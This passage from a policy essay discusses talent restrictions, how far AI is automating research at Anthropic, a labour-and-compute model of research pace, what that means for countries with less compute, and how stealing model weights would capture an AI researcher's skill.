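Supporters of restrictions can rightly answer that averages hide the most important cases. One researcher like Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, may be worth more to China than dozens of ordinary engineers. But a visa officer in 2015 could not have known which student would found such a company. Screening people for work on particular secrets is easier to defend than excluding a nationality.

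### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research could make all of these controls less important. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Models have improved a great deal since, so people can probably delegate much more now.

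METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier is newer, but it doesn't show how much of the work AI had taken over. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If its research compute grew as fast, then by Tadepalli's equation, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, that alone would raise the pace by a factor of

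4^0.45 ≈ 1.87

and research labour would have needed to grow by only about 13% to explain the rest. Ordinary hiring could have done that. If research compute merely doubled, labour must have doubled too, and AI probably supplied a good part of it.

A country with few researchers would gain most from AI systems that can do research, provided it had the chips to run them. Today, a follower with equally good researchers but a twentieth of the leader's research compute would still progress at about a quarter of the leader's pace. If AI did all the research on both sides, the follower could also run only a twentieth as many AI researchers, and its pace would fall to a twentieth of the leader's. The equation behind these estimates may not hold that far from present conditions, but as research came to depend less on people, it would clearly depend more on chips, which governments can at least count.

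Know-how would also become easier to steal if AI systems did the research. Today, a rival that wants a company's tacit knowledge has to hire its staff one by one, and each of them knows only part of the work. An AI researcher's skill is stored in its weights, so a thief who copied them would get all of it.
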